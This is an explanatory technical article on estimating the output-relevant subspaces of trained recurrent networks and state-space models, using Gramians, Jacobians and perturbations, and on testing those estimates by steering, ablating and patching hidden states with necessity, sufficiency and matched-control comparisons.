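# Testing estimated output-relevant subspaces of trained networks by intervention

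## What is an output-relevant subspace, and what does an estimate of one predict?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state can have hundreds of dimensions while the output has only a few, and many changes to the state may never affect the output. The network's output-relevant subspace consists of the directions in which a change to the state alters present or later outputs by more than a stated threshold. Engineers estimate this subspace to shrink networks, and researchers who study networks' inner workings estimate it to explain or redirect what a network does. They use derivatives, small trial perturbations or recordings of the network's activity. These estimates can be wrong, and the direct way to test one is to change the state, let the network keep running and compare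 the outputs. Most of the evidence from such tests comes from small networks and recent preprints.

### A state, an update and a readout

Two functions describe a recurrent network. The update f computes the next state from the present state h and the present input x, and the readout g turns the state into the output y:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), x(t)),  y(t) = g(h(t))

*Realization theory of recurrent neural networks and rational systems* (Defourneau and Petreczky, 2019) uses a continuous-time definition in which f applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of a weighted sum of state and input, and g is a matrix. Replacing the nonlinear function with the identity gives a linear system of the kind control engineers study.

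State-space models, a family of sequence models for language, images and audio, keep the update linear in the state by design. Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, write the core of such a model as

h(t+1) = A h(t) + B x(t),  y(t) = C h(t) + D x(t)

with four matrices that training sets. In the "selective" variety the matrices also depend on the input, so they change from step to step, but for any given input sequence the update is still linear in the state. The linear part sits inside a layer, with nonlinear functions around it. Exact statements about A, B and C therefore hold for the output of that layer, and only approximately for the output of a whole model.

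### Observable and controllable directions

Suppose someone adds a vector δ to the state of a linear system at step 0 and leaves the inputs alone. After k steps the state differs by Aᵏδ from what it would have been, and the output differs by CAᵏδ. The inputs and the original state drop out of the calculation. Stacking these output changes from step 0 up to a horizon H gives the finite-horizon observability matrix:

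O(H) = C stacked on CA, CA², …, CAᴴ

The product O(H)δ lists every output change within the horizon. If any entry is nonzero, δ is an observable direction for that horizon. Otherwise, the change to the state cannot be detected from the output within the horizon.

The observability Gramian adds a measure of how visible a direction is:

Q(H) = CᵀC + AᵀCᵀCA + … + (Aᴴ)ᵀCᵀCAᴴ = O(H)ᵀO(H)

For any δ, the number δᵀQ(H)δ is the sum of the squared output changes up to step H. If the system is stable, meaning its state decays to zero when the inputs stop, Q(H) converges to a limit Q as H grows. This limit satisfies Q = AᵀQA + CᵀC, so we can compute it by solving that equation instead of summing the series.

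A second Gramian covers the other end of the system, the inputs:

P = BBᵀ + ABBᵀAᵀ + A²BBᵀ(A²)ᵀ + …

P is large along controllable directions, those in which the inputs can move the state. When the inputs are uncorrelated noise of unit variance, P equals the covariance of the hidden state, so researchers often use the covariance of recorded states to measure controllability in trained networks. Control engineers also combine P and Q by taking the square roots of the eigenvalues of PQ, known as Hankel singular values. These are large only for directions in which the inputs can move the state and the state affects the outputs.

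### An example with three coordinates

In this example, the state has three coordinates. The rows of A are (0.9, 0.5, 0), (0, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 0.95), and the readout C = (1, 0, 0) returns the first coordinate. Adding 1 to one coordinate at step 0 changes the output as follows.

| Coordinate pushed | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.085 |
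| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Coordinate 2 has no immediate effect on the output, but it feeds coordinate 1, and through coordinate 1 its effect grows to about 1.35 at step 6 before fading. Examining only the immediate readout would therefore reveal a single output-relevant direction, while a horizon of one step is enough to find the second. No horizon finds a third, because neither the output nor the other coordinates depend on coordinate 3, even though a perturbation there decays more slowly than one to either of the other coordinates would on its own. If the input fed only coordinate 3, with B = (0, 0, 1)ᵀ, then P would be about 10.3 along that coordinate and zero everywhere else, so all the activity the input caused would lie in a direction with no effect on the output.

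*GHOST* (2026), a method for removing state dimensions from the selective state-space model Mamba2, uses a short horizon. It keeps only the term for the immediate readout, whereas a full measure would sum over all later steps. The justification is that a state's influence decays exponentially, so the first term dominates, and the shortcut avoids a backward pass through time. This reasoning holds when every coordinate decays at the same rate, none feeds another and the readout stays fixed. In the example, every coordinate decays, but the shortcut still misses coordinate 2. In a selective model, the readout also changes with the input, so a later readout may depend on a direction that the present one does not.

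### Estimating the subspace in a trained network

A nonlinear network has no single A or C. What a push does depends on the state that receives it and on the inputs that follow. The usual remedy is to linearize: run the network in some context, and at each step compute the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives, which gives the best linear prediction of the effect of a small change. Write J(k) for the Jacobian of the update at step k and C(k) for that of the readout. By the chain rule, the first-order effect of a push on all outputs up to the horizon is the matrix

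R = C(0) stacked on C(1)J(0), C(2)J(1)J(0), and so on

In a linear system, R equals O(H). In *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) computed an operator of this type for a world model, a network that learns to predict how an environment will change. The environment was a simulated box in which two discs move and collide, and the model's hidden state had 192 dimensions. They ran the model for eight steps without further observations, collected the eight position and velocity coordinates it predicted at each step, and differentiated the resulting 64 numbers with respect to the hidden state. These numbers did not include the immediate output.

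Each such matrix is specific to one state in one run, so researchers average RᵀR to get one estimate for many contexts. *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests* (Hamadouche and Hussain, 2026) does this for image classifiers without recurrence, treating the layers as time steps. The average measures how strongly a push in a given direction moves the output, in mean square over the sampled inputs. Researchers average the products rather than the Jacobians because a direction that raises the output in half of the contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half would cancel out of a mean Jacobian, even though it affects the output in every context.

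The alternative is to perturb the state and record how the output changes. *emgr* (Himpe, 2016) defines an empirical observability Gramian this way. The experimenter pushes coordinate i by an amount d in one run and coordinate j by the same amount in another, then multiplies the two output deviations at each time and sums the products. Dividing by d² and averaging over several values of d gives entry (i, j) of the matrix. For a stable linear system, the procedure returns the ordinary Gramian if the deviations are centred correctly. For a nonlinear system, it includes effects that a derivative leaves out, because the pushes are finite. It also needs more runs, at least one per coordinate, per size and per context, which is 192 for every context and size in a network like Chen and Liu's.

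Both routes end with a singular value decomposition of R. This gives perpendicular directions in the hidden state, called the right singular vectors, and a singular value σ for each one. A unit push in one of these directions causes an output change of length σ. The same directions are the eigenvectors of RᵀR, with eigenvalues σ². The researcher keeps the r directions with the largest σ and calls their span the output-relevant subspace. The choice of r is called the rank cut.

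A common rule chooses the smallest r whose directions account for a fixed share of the sum of the σ². Chen and Liu set the share at 90%. Hamadouche and Hussain set it at 99.99%, and in a digit classifier with four layers of 256 units they kept 218, 218, 215 and 10 directions. A subspace can be small just because there are few outputs. The digit classifier has ten outputs and a linear readout from its last layer, so at most ten directions in that layer could matter, whatever the network learned. Chen and Liu used 64 numbers as outputs, so at least 128 of the 192 state directions must have no first-order effect on them, also regardless of training.

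In the example, r depends on both the horizon and the threshold, so its value is not very informative about a network without them. With outputs compared from step 0 to step 3, the eigenvalues of Q are 4.55, 0.60 and 0, and the first direction accounts for 88% of the total. A 90% cut keeps two directions and an 85% cut keeps one. A unit push along the direction that the 85% cut drops still changes the four outputs by 0.77 in total length, compared with 2.13 for the direction it keeps. If the comparison runs over all future steps, the first direction accounts for 93.5%, so the 90% cut also keeps only one.

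A researcher can also choose the rank by testing the effects of interventions. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) recorded activity in the same two-disc environment and took candidate directions from the differences between hidden states in original runs and in runs with an edited velocity. They then tried a list of ranks fixed in advance. Rank 4 was the smallest at which a single edit to the state met their criteria for making the model's predictions follow the altered course. They state that this result gives a way to intervene on the network for one kind of edit and does not show that the state is four-dimensional.

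### Choices that enter the estimate

Apart from the horizon and threshold, the contexts matter most. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, linearized small feedforward networks around different inputs and found that when a neuron's activation function saturates, so that it barely responds to its input, the dominant direction moves to a different group of neurons. The networks had only four and six hidden neurons, so the result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect would be in a large model. Islam and Bhadani (2026), in *Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs*, computed Gramians along the trajectories of a network that had learned the behaviour of a simple electrical circuit. They read a full-rank Gramian only as a local, first-order sign that the output reveals the state. In a network with several resting states, two very different states can give identical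 outputs, and no calculation along a single trajectory would detect this.

Perturbation size matters wherever the network is nonlinear. A very small perturbation measures the derivative, while a larger one measures its average over a stretch of state space that the network may not visit in normal use. *Comparing (Empirical-Gramian-Based) Model Order Reduction Algorithms* (2020) sensibly recommends choosing sizes that reflect the region in which the system operates.

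The estimate also depends on the units of the outputs and the hidden state. If one output is a position and the researcher switches from metres to centimetres, its squared changes grow ten-thousandfold and it dominates the estimate. Chen and Liu avoid this with fixed weights that put positions and velocities on a common scale. For the hidden state, Chahine and colleagues note that any invertible change of coordinates in a linear system preserves the relation between inputs and outputs. Such a change does alter which pushes have length one, and therefore the ordering of the directions. Hankel singular values stay the same under these changes, but an experimenter who edits a state still has to choose coordinates in which to measure the edit's length.

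### What the estimate predicts

An estimated subspace implies three predictions about experiments. The first is that changing the state by δ within the subspace will change the outputs by about Rδ, where R is the response matrix. This prediction requires R as well as the list of directions, because the directions alone imply only that some output will change, not which one or by how much.

The second prediction is that edits outside the subspace leave the output nearly unchanged. To first order, an edit perpendicular to the r directions that the researcher kept changes the stacked outputs by at most the next singular value, σ₍ᵣ₊₁₎, times the length of the edit. In the example with the 85% cut, that bound is 0.77 per unit, which is too large to guarantee a nearly unchanged output, so the discarded singular value is more informative than the percentage. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure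 in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) contains a simple case of the contrast between inside and outside edits. A navigation network that started from the state of a solved run typically settled after about 50 steps instead of 250. Randomizing the dimensions that a correlation analysis had ranked highest returned the settling time to about 250 steps, while randomizing the uncorrelated dimensions reportedly made no difference. A fair comparison of inside and outside edits needs controls, such as random edits of equal length.

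The third prediction is that the first two also hold in contexts not used for the estimate, such as other inputs, time steps or task conditions. A claim about "the" output-relevant subspace of a network requires this prediction, but a claim about one recorded state does not.

A good fit to the probing data establishes none of this. A 90% cut leaves at most 10% of the squared response unexplained in any network, even an untrained one, so part of the fit is automatic. Even a perfect fit can mislead. Suppose that in the example the link from coordinate 2 to coordinate 1, the 0.5 in A, works only when a certain cue is in the input, and that no probing run contains the cue. The estimate will then include only coordinate 1 and will fit every recorded response exactly. More runs without the cue would not change it, but when the cue is present, a push on coordinate 2 will move the output.

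Estimates from derivatives have a further gap, because a derivative describes an infinitely small change and is computed without making an actual one. Chen and Liu state that their linear relation need not hold for edits of the size they care about, and linear predictions do fail for large edits.

Recorded activity is even weaker evidence. If coordinates 1 and 3 of the example were exactly proportional in every recording, a regression of the output on the state could attribute coordinate 1's effect to coordinate 3 and fit as well as the correct model. Separating their effects requires changing one coordinate while holding the other fixed.

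## How are interventions inside and outside the subspace compared?

To test an estimated subspace, an experimenter edits the part of the hidden state that lies inside it, separately edits the part outside it, and compares the effects on the output.

### Splitting, editing and running on

Let the r columns of a matrix U be perpendicular unit vectors that span the estimated subspace. The matrix P = UUᵀ projects any state onto the subspace, and I − P, where I is the identity matrix, returns the remainder:

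h = Ph + (I − P)h

The experimenter runs the network in a chosen context to a chosen time step and copies the state h. The network continues from one copy unedited, as the base run. In the other copy, the experimenter changes either Ph or (I − P)h, adds the two components back together and lets the network continue with its weights unchanged. The experimenter then measures the difference between the two runs' outputs over the horizon, or the difference in a task score that depends on those outputs.

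| Edit | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with strength α | h + αv, where Pv = v | h + αv, where Pv = 0 |
| Ablation to a mean state m | Pm + (I − P)h | Ph + (I − P)m |
| Ablation to a random state n | Pn + (I − P)h | Ph + (I − P)n |
| Patching from another run's state d | Pd + (I − P)h | Ph + (I − P)d |

Some researchers ablate a component by setting it to zero, which is simple, but the component may never be zero in normal use. Replacing it with its mean keeps it closer to its usual values, and replacing it with a random state from an unrelated run also preserves the usual spread of those values.

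The runs being compared need the same inputs and the same random numbers. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained recurrent networks whose only input is noise, and started 30 runs from the same state with different noise. From some starting states, the runs drifted apart, and a few switched to a different output while others did not. These differences arose without any edit, so an experimenter who used new noise in each run would have mistaken them for effects of an edit.

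When a network controls something, changing its output also changes its later inputs. The experimenter can replay the recorded inputs, which isolates the network, or let the environment respond, which measures the effect on behaviour. A small early difference can grow much larger when the environment responds, so results from the two set-ups are not interchangeable.

In the three-coordinate example, suppose the state is (1, 2, 3) and no further input arrives. The outputs at steps 0 to 3 are 1, 1.9, 2.51 and 2.90. If the estimate contains only coordinate 1, setting the component outside it to zero changes the outputs to 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. The difference from step 1 onwards shows that the estimate is missing a direction. If the estimate contains coordinates 1 and 2, setting the outside component to zero leaves the outputs unchanged.

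### Necessity and sufficiency

Suppose a donor state d produces some behaviour that the base run lacks. Patching in the whole of d shows how much of the behaviour a patch can transfer at all, and this measurement doesn't depend on the estimated subspace. The experimenter then builds two hybrids from d and a random state n. The hybrid Pd + (I − P)n keeps the part of d inside the subspace and randomizes the rest. If the behaviour survives, the inside part is sufficient for it. The hybrid Pn + (I − P)d randomizes the inside part and keeps the rest of d. If the behaviour disappears, the inside part is necessary for it.

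An estimate can pass one test and fail the other. An estimate that includes only some of the relevant directions may well pass the necessity test, since breaking part of a mechanism often breaks the behaviour, but it tends to fail the sufficiency test. If the network holds the same information both inside and outside the subspace, the estimate is sufficient but not necessary.

Neither test limits the size of the subspace. With P = I, the subspace is the whole state, so the sufficiency hybrid is an ordinary whole-state patch, the necessity hybrid is pure noise, and the estimate passes both tests. Showing that only a few directions matter therefore requires testing at different values of r to find the smallest subspace that is still sufficient.

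A subspace can pass a necessity test for the wrong reason more easily than a sufficiency test. Noise in any direction can ruin the output by pushing the state far from any that occurred in training, but it rarely produces a competent behaviour that was absent before. A successful transplant is therefore better evidence than a ruined output, although the patched state may act through a pathway that the network does not ordinarily use.

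### What the controls rule out

An edit inside the subspace may change the output more than one outside it just because it is larger. In a linear network, doubling an edit's length doubles its effect, so the two edits need equal length. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses a strict version of this control.

In this 2026 paper, the researchers used language models that had to answer at once. They rotated each model's hidden state towards an average of states from written-out reasoning, using only states they had labelled as recovering the right answer. For the control, they averaged states with the opposite label from the same reasoning and layer, and rescaled the result to the same length. They rotated the hidden state instead of adding a vector to it because addition also changes the state's length.

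Comparing pushes of equal length is not always fair. If the state usually varies by 10 units along one direction and by 0.1 along another, a push of length 1 is minor along the first and extreme along the second. Reporting each push in standard deviations as well as in length shows how large it is relative to the state's usual variation.

Reversing a push separates a directional effect from general disturbance. To first order, the opposite push causes the opposite output change. If both pushes move the output the same way, the cause is curvature or damage. Chen and Liu pushed the state of their world model both ways along each of 52 directions, by a tenth of the length of the velocity edit they were studying, and averaged the sizes of the two output changes. This average does not depend on which direction is called positive, but it does not show whether the two changes were opposite.

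Ablation needs different controls. Ablating a random subspace of the same dimension r shows whether losing any r dimensions would have done the same harm. However, this usually removes much less of the state's activity than ablating the estimated subspace. The experimenter can correct for this by choosing control directions that carry the same total variance as the estimated subspace, which rules out the amount of activity removed as the cause of the harm (highly active directions need not be relevant to the output).

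*Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) illustrates how much the two baselines can differ. For a model that outputs actions, the researchers estimated the eight directions in a layer to which the action objective was most sensitive. These captured up to 45% of the squared length of gradients on held-out data, compared with about 0.3% for eight random directions. To judge how much information about the future the same directions held, the researchers used a stricter baseline of random subspaces that followed the covariance of the data. In 24 of 30 layers, the action-sensitive directions held less of this information than 97.5% of the random subspaces did. The first comparison concerns gradients and the second concerns decoding, so neither tests an edit, but an experimenter can draw control subspaces for an ablation in the same way.

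### Why a random direction is a weak control

A random direction in the full hidden state is partly inside the subspace and partly outside. Let R be the response matrix, with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, and let v be a random unit vector in d dimensions. To first order, the mean squared effect of pushing along v is

(σ₁² + σ₂² + … ) / d

Suppose that the hidden state has 192 dimensions and that all sensitivity lies in 4 of them. For random unit vectors drawn from those 4, the same sum is divided by 4 instead of 192. The root-mean-square effect of a random unit vector drawn from all 192 dimensions is therefore √(4/192), or about 14%, of the effect of one drawn from the 4, however the sensitivity is distributed among them. If the four directions are equally sensitive, 90% of vectors drawn from all 192 dimensions have between 6% and 22% of the inside effect.

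The numbers 4 and 192 match the dimensions of the edit subspace and hidden state in Liu and Chen's world model, but the assumption about sensitivity is only for illustration.

On average, an inside push has seven times the effect of a random push, and this factor reflects only the dimensions. Even with a poor estimate, an inside push has a much larger effect than a random one. The table compares a correct estimate with one that contains one sensitive direction and three that have no effect, again assuming equal sensitivity. A unit push along a sensitive direction has an effect of 1.

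| Unit push | All four directions found | One of four found |
|---|---|---|
| Random, inside the estimate | 1 | 0.50 |
| Random, whole state | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Random, outside the estimate | 0 | 0.13 |
| Most effective push outside the estimate | 0 | 1 |

Pushes inside the poor estimate have 3.5 times the effect of the whole-state control, even though the estimate misses three quarters of the sensitive directions. It is better to draw the control only from the complement, the set of directions perpendicular to the estimate, because a correct estimate would then give a control effect of zero, and any clear effect counts against the estimate. Even so, noise can hide an effect as small as 0.13. The largest effect outside the estimate is much more informative. The experimenter can look for it by computing the leading singular vector of R(I − P) and pushing the real network in that direction. If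 the estimate of R is wrong, a direct search over outside pushes may find an effect that the calculation misses.

*Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (2026) uses both kinds of random control. A task vector makes a language model carry out a task when added to its hidden state. The researchers split such a vector along two estimated directions. As controls, they split it along two random directions from the whole state and along two random directions from the complement of the estimated plane. They repeated each control with five random seeds and tuned the strengths of its two parts. Trying many strengths and keeping the best raises the score for almost any direction, so untuned controls would make the estimated directions look better than they are.

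### Transplanting a solved maze

The clearest pair of necessity and sufficiency tests in a recurrent network comes from maze navigation. Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, trained a network with 128 hidden units to reach a goal in randomly generated 10-by-10 mazes. Its input covers only the 3-by-3 patch around its position. When it reaches the goal, the environment returns it to the start without resetting its hidden state, so information from one trip can shorten the next. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* reported the same kind of test a year later.

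To find the subspace, the researchers repeatedly fed the network the observations along a path until its hidden state settled into a loop. In the later work, they started from 100,000 random states, waited 1,000 steps and kept only loops that produced the actions of the original path. They represented each loop by its centre, and each path by an image whose brightness fades with distance from the path. They then used canonical correlation analysis to find pairs of directions, one in the hidden states and one in the images, along which the two were most strongly correlated. The first ten pairs had correlations above 0.7. Li and Liu usually kept the top 5 to 10 dimensions, while the later work does not give its cutoff.

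To test the subspace, the researchers took a hidden state from a network that had already settled on a good route, edited it, and used it to start a new run. They then recorded how many steps the network needed to settle on a route.

| Starting hidden state | Most common settling time |
|---|---|
| Zero | about 250 steps |
| Whole solved state | about 50 steps |
| Solved inside, random outside | about 50 steps |
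| Random inside, solved outside | about 250 steps |

The subspace therefore passed both the sufficiency test and the necessity test.

The subspace contained 5 to 10 of the 128 dimensions. Randomizing the 118 or more dimensions outside it was harmless, while randomizing the 10 or fewer inside it was harmful, so the number of dimensions disturbed cannot explain the difference. Randomizing the inside also returned the settling time to that of a fresh start. If the noise had simply broken the network, the network would probably have done worse than one that started with no information about the maze.

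The figures call for caution because they are peaks of histograms, and a peak can stay at 50 steps while more runs fail or take very long. Li and Liu describe navigation with a randomized outside only as working "relatively well". They also report that signals from random or weakly correlated dimensions gave negligible gains, but they give no figures. The canonical directions are not perpendicular in the hidden state, so the researchers had to convert the state to canonical coordinates, replace some of them and convert back. An edit's length in those coordinates differs from its length in the hidden state, which makes it harder to compare edits of equal norm. The conversion may also lose part of the state, but that loss does not explain the failure in the other test, because the transplanted inside went through the same conversion and still gave 50 steps.

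The two papers should count as one result for now. Li is the first author of both, and the later paper's acknowledgements thank Liu. The mazes, type of network, training method and peaks match. The later paper mentions hidden states of 256 to 512 dimensions, so the trained networks may differ, but the researchers do not say whether they trained a new network for this test. Neither paper includes a replication by an independent group, and both tests cover only the maze task.

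### Silencing and doubling groups of neurons

Torre and colleagues compared edits to different groups of neurons, each of which defines a subspace along the network's own coordinates. Their networks imitate hidden Markov models, which are random processes that jump between a few unobserved states, each with its own probabilities for the symbols it emits. The network they examined most closely had 150 hidden units and imitated a two-state process. Its activity stayed in one region of the hidden state for a while and then moved quickly to another.

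The researchers identified six "kick neurons", three for each direction of crossing, whose activity rose when a crossing began. Two larger groups, containing about 70 neurons, accumulated noise and drove the kick neurons. The researchers multiplied either the activity of the kick neurons or the noise drive from the larger groups by 0 or 2. They ran each version for 60 steps from the same starting states with the same noise.

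Multiplying the activity by 0 kept the network in its current region, while multiplying it by 2 made the network cross and overshoot the opposite region. At the first step, these edits are equal in size and opposite in sign, because one removes the activity and the other adds the same amount again. The opposite results are therefore hard to explain as general damage. The comparison is less exact after the first step because the scaling continues and the runs diverge.

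As a control, the researchers manipulated neurons outside the noise-accumulating groups, and the network continued to switch. The less active these control neurons were, the weaker this evidence is, because scaling a quiet group changes little. The scaling factor also alters the network's dynamics throughout the run. Silencing removed the eigenvalues of the Jacobian associated with cycling between regions, while doubling left their number unchanged. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what the neurons do in the running network than about the effect of a single edit to the state.

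### Removing a language model's character count

The same comparison works in a language model, using the hidden vector passed from layer to layer in place of a recurrent state. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. They averaged the hidden vector for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that six principal components captured 95% of the variation among the averages.

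Setting the leading components to zero in one early layer raised the model's prediction error substantially only where the next token was a line break. The researchers compared this with removing a random subspace of the same dimension. That control is weak because, as in the 4-of-192 calculation, a few random directions in a large hidden vector contain almost none of the character-count signal. The contrast between line breaks and other tokens is better evidence, because broad damage to the model would have raised the error on ordinary words too.

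Within the six-dimensional subspace, they also replaced the average activation for the true count, 42 characters in their example, with the average for other counts. They did this in three neighbouring layers at the last two tokens and left the outside component intact. The replacement was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. This shows that editing the inside component can change the decision, but not that the inside component can support the decision when the outside is random. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a subspace found from one set of features may carry others, so ablating it can remove those too. They consider the risk smaller here because the character count is active at almost every token.

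### What a null result outside leaves open

If edits outside the subspace have no visible effect, the experimenter still has to show that the effect is below the threshold in the definition of an output-relevant subspace. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a few noisy runs can miss a large effect. Comparing an upper confidence limit on the effect with the threshold tests this directly.

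A short horizon misses delayed effects, such as that of coordinate 2 in the three-coordinate example, and a measurement taken only late can miss brief ones. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* added random noise to the hidden state of maze-running networks, and the state soon returned to its usual loop. An edit outside the subspace could therefore change several early actions and still leave the settling time near 50 steps. Recovery took much longer in two video games, Bossfight and Bigfish, so the same kind of edit might have a lasting effect there.

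The choice of contexts and outputs matters just as much. Someone who tested the character-count subspace only on text without line breaks would have seen little effect and might have discarded it as irrelevant. In the maze experiments, settling time is a single score that can be the same for two networks with different routes or different probabilities for each move.

Testing directions one at a time also leaves combinations untested. This is harmless in a linear system, where the effects of separate pushes add up. In a nonlinear network, two coordinates may each hold a sufficient copy of the same signal, so that the behaviour survives removing either one but not both. Coordinates can also gate each other. If the output is the product of two coordinates and the first is zero in the tested state, pushing the second has no effect unless the first is changed too. Randomizing all the dimensions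 outside the subspace at once, as in the maze experiments, covers many combinations of outside edits, but only while the coordinates inside hold the values of a solved maze. The same outside dimensions could matter if the inside values were different.

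## Are the directions of largest activity the ones that move the output?

In some trained networks, the directions of largest activity nearly coincide with the ones that move the output, and in others they differ greatly. Many studies of recurrent networks start with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which recorded hidden states vary most, and then treat the few leading components as the subspace in which the network computes. However, the variance along a direction measures how far the state moves along it in normal use, not how much the output would change if someone pushed the state that way.

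### Why variance and output relevance come apart

Since the controllability Gramian P of a linear system is also its state covariance under noise input, the principal components are the directions that inputs drive most easily. In *Identifying Feedforward and Feedback Controllable Subspaces of Neural Population Dynamics*, Kumar, Frank and Bouchard (2024) express this as a volume. Among subspaces of a given dimension, the leading principal components span the one with the largest volume of states that inputs of limited energy can reach. This calculation doesn't use the readout matrix C, so replacing C would change which directions matter for the output without changing the principal components.

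The dynamics can also make the direction of largest activity differ from the direction with the largest effect on the output, even when the readout covers the whole state. For example, we can use the first two coordinates of the earlier three-coordinate example, send independent unit noise into both, and count both as outputs. The first principal component then has 93% of the variance and lies 9 degrees from coordinate 1, where activity from both coordinates collects. The direction with the largest effect on the outputs lies 70 degrees from coordinate 1, because a push on coordinate 2 persists there for a while and also feeds coordinate 1. Over all future steps, a unit push along the second principal component causes 2.7 times as much squared output change as one along the first, even though the second has only 7% of the variance.

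The cause is the one-way link from coordinate 2 to coordinate 1, which makes A non-normal, meaning its eigenvectors are not perpendicular. If A were symmetric, with noise entering and outputs leaving at every coordinate, P would equal the observability Gramian Q, and the principal components would be the most output-relevant directions. Kumar and colleagues simulated 200-dimensional linear networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, which are always non-normal. They compared the principal components with the directions that are easiest to estimate and regulate by feedback, and found that the angle between the two subspaces grew almost steadily as the networks became more non-normal.

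### Networks with small and large readouts

Readout size strongly affects how well the principal components of a trained network line up with its output. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, start from an identity for a single output z, a readout vector w and a state x:

z = ρ ‖w‖ ‖x‖

Here ρ is the cosine of the angle between w and x, and the double bars denote length. The task fixes z. A network that has to stay stable under noise cannot make its activity very small, so a longer w requires a smaller ρ. If z must be 1 and the state x has length 10, a readout w of length 0.1 requires ρ = 1, while one of length 10 requires ρ = 0.01.

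A small readout therefore leads to "aligned" dynamics, in which the largest components of activity generate the output. A large one leads to "oblique" dynamics, in which the output is a minor part of the activity and the largest components are almost perpendicular to the readout. The researchers confirmed this on five neuroscience tasks, with five networks for each task and readout size. They set the readout's initial size and then trained all the weights. Small readouts grew somewhat, but the gap between small and large remained.

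They looked most closely at a task in which two outputs must trace a circle, clockwise or anticlockwise depending on an initial cue. The table compares an aligned and an oblique network on this task.

| Measurement | Aligned (small readout) | Oblique (large readout) |
|---|---|---|
| Components needed for 90% of the variance | 4 | 5 |
| Fit of the output from the two largest components (R²) | 0.99 | 0.005 |
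| Lasting effect of a push along the first component | Shift in the timing of the output | Shift in the timing of the output |
| Lasting effect of a push along the readout | Visible | None visible |

In the oblique network, the two largest components rotated in the same direction whichever way the output turned. Fitting the output well (R² above 0.9) required eight components. Five components captured 90% of the variance, but keeping only those would have lost much of the output.

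In the perturbation test, the researchers shifted the state once by a fixed length along either the readout or the first principal component, then compared the run with an unperturbed copy. In the oblique network, the shift along the readout immediately moved the output to about 80, much further than in the aligned network, but the output then returned to normal. The shift along the principal component had a smaller immediate effect but left the output permanently out of sync with the unperturbed copy's.

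To compare the five tasks, the researchers computed the task error for pushes of various sizes along the readout and along the two largest components. The ratio of the two errors was close to 1 in aligned networks and much smaller than 1 in oblique ones. They started measuring the error some time after the push, so these ratios omit the immediate deflection.

The readout direction in the oblique network is highly output-relevant when the horizon includes the present output, but it hardly matters when the horizon starts later, and the principal components matter instead. The leading components barely contribute to the output at any one moment, but they sustain the activity that produces later outputs, so the near-zero fit in the table is not evidence that they are irrelevant.

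Oblique networks also learn to suppress noise along the readout, through negative feedback. In all five tasks, their activity fluctuated less in that direction than in random ones, whereas in aligned networks it fluctuated more. In an oblique network, then, low variance along a direction can be a consequence of the output's sensitivity to it, and a variance cut would discard exactly that direction. This could affect many published analyses, because standard software starts training with large readouts. (Without noise in training, large readouts can instead produce unstable solutions that are neither aligned nor oblique.)

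### Setting the leading components by hand

A more direct way to test principal components is to overwrite them while the network runs. In the preprint *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) trained agents to move along a virtual track and stop in a reward zone. A cue marked the zone on half of the trials. On the rest, the network had to compute the agent's location by adding up its speed, which varied from step to step. The first two principal components of the network's activity formed a loop from which the researchers could read the agent's location.

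At every time step they converted the state to principal components, replaced some of them with chosen values and converted it back. The agent did not stop anywhere on the track when they fixed the first two components at values typical of places far from the reward zone, but it stopped at all locations when the values were typical of the zone or just before it. On trials with a cue, the agent responded to the cue only when the fixed values corresponded to places near the zone. So in this network two high-variance directions control the decision to stop.

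When the researchers set all but the first four components to their mean values, the agent could still track location but collected less reward. It needed 15 components to earn more than 99% of the reward, and more than 35 when its speeds came from a distribution not used in training.

Variance also poorly predicted how important individual components were. The sixth component explained 4.1% of the variance, but fixing it at its mean cut performance on trials without a cue by 93%. The third seemed to matter only when the speeds were unfamiliar. Fixing later components barely reduced how accurately a decoder could recover location, so a decoding analysis would have missed their effect on behaviour.

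The sixth component's effect probably did not come from pushing the network into abnormal activity. With that component fixed, the state stayed on its usual loop and the neurons fired within their usual range. Increasing all recurrent weights by 10%, by contrast, drove the activity far from the loop. A closer control would be to fix a random direction with the same 4.1% of the variance, like the matched controls described in the previous section.

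### Directions of the weight matrix

Researchers can also look for the important directions in a network's recurrent weights. These differ from the hidden-state directions discussed so far because removing one changes the rule that updates the state at every step. Ablating a hidden-state direction changes only the state the rule is applied to.

Krause, Cook and colleagues, in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, studied networks of 100 units with a recurrent weight matrix W. More than 95% of the variance in their activity lay in fewer than ten dimensions, but the weights themselves were high-dimensional. To find out how many dimensions of W the network needed, the researchers removed a unit vector a from its columns:

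Ŵ = W − a(aᵀW)

They then ran the original and the altered network for one step from the same state and measured the distance between their results. At each of more than 100 states along the network's average trajectories, they found the vector a that made this distance largest. They scaled each vector by its effect, combined the scaled vectors in one matrix and took its singular value decomposition. The resulting directions, ordered by singular value, are the operative dimensions of the columns. A similar procedure gives the operative dimensions of the rows, which concern the patterns of activity that the weights respond to.

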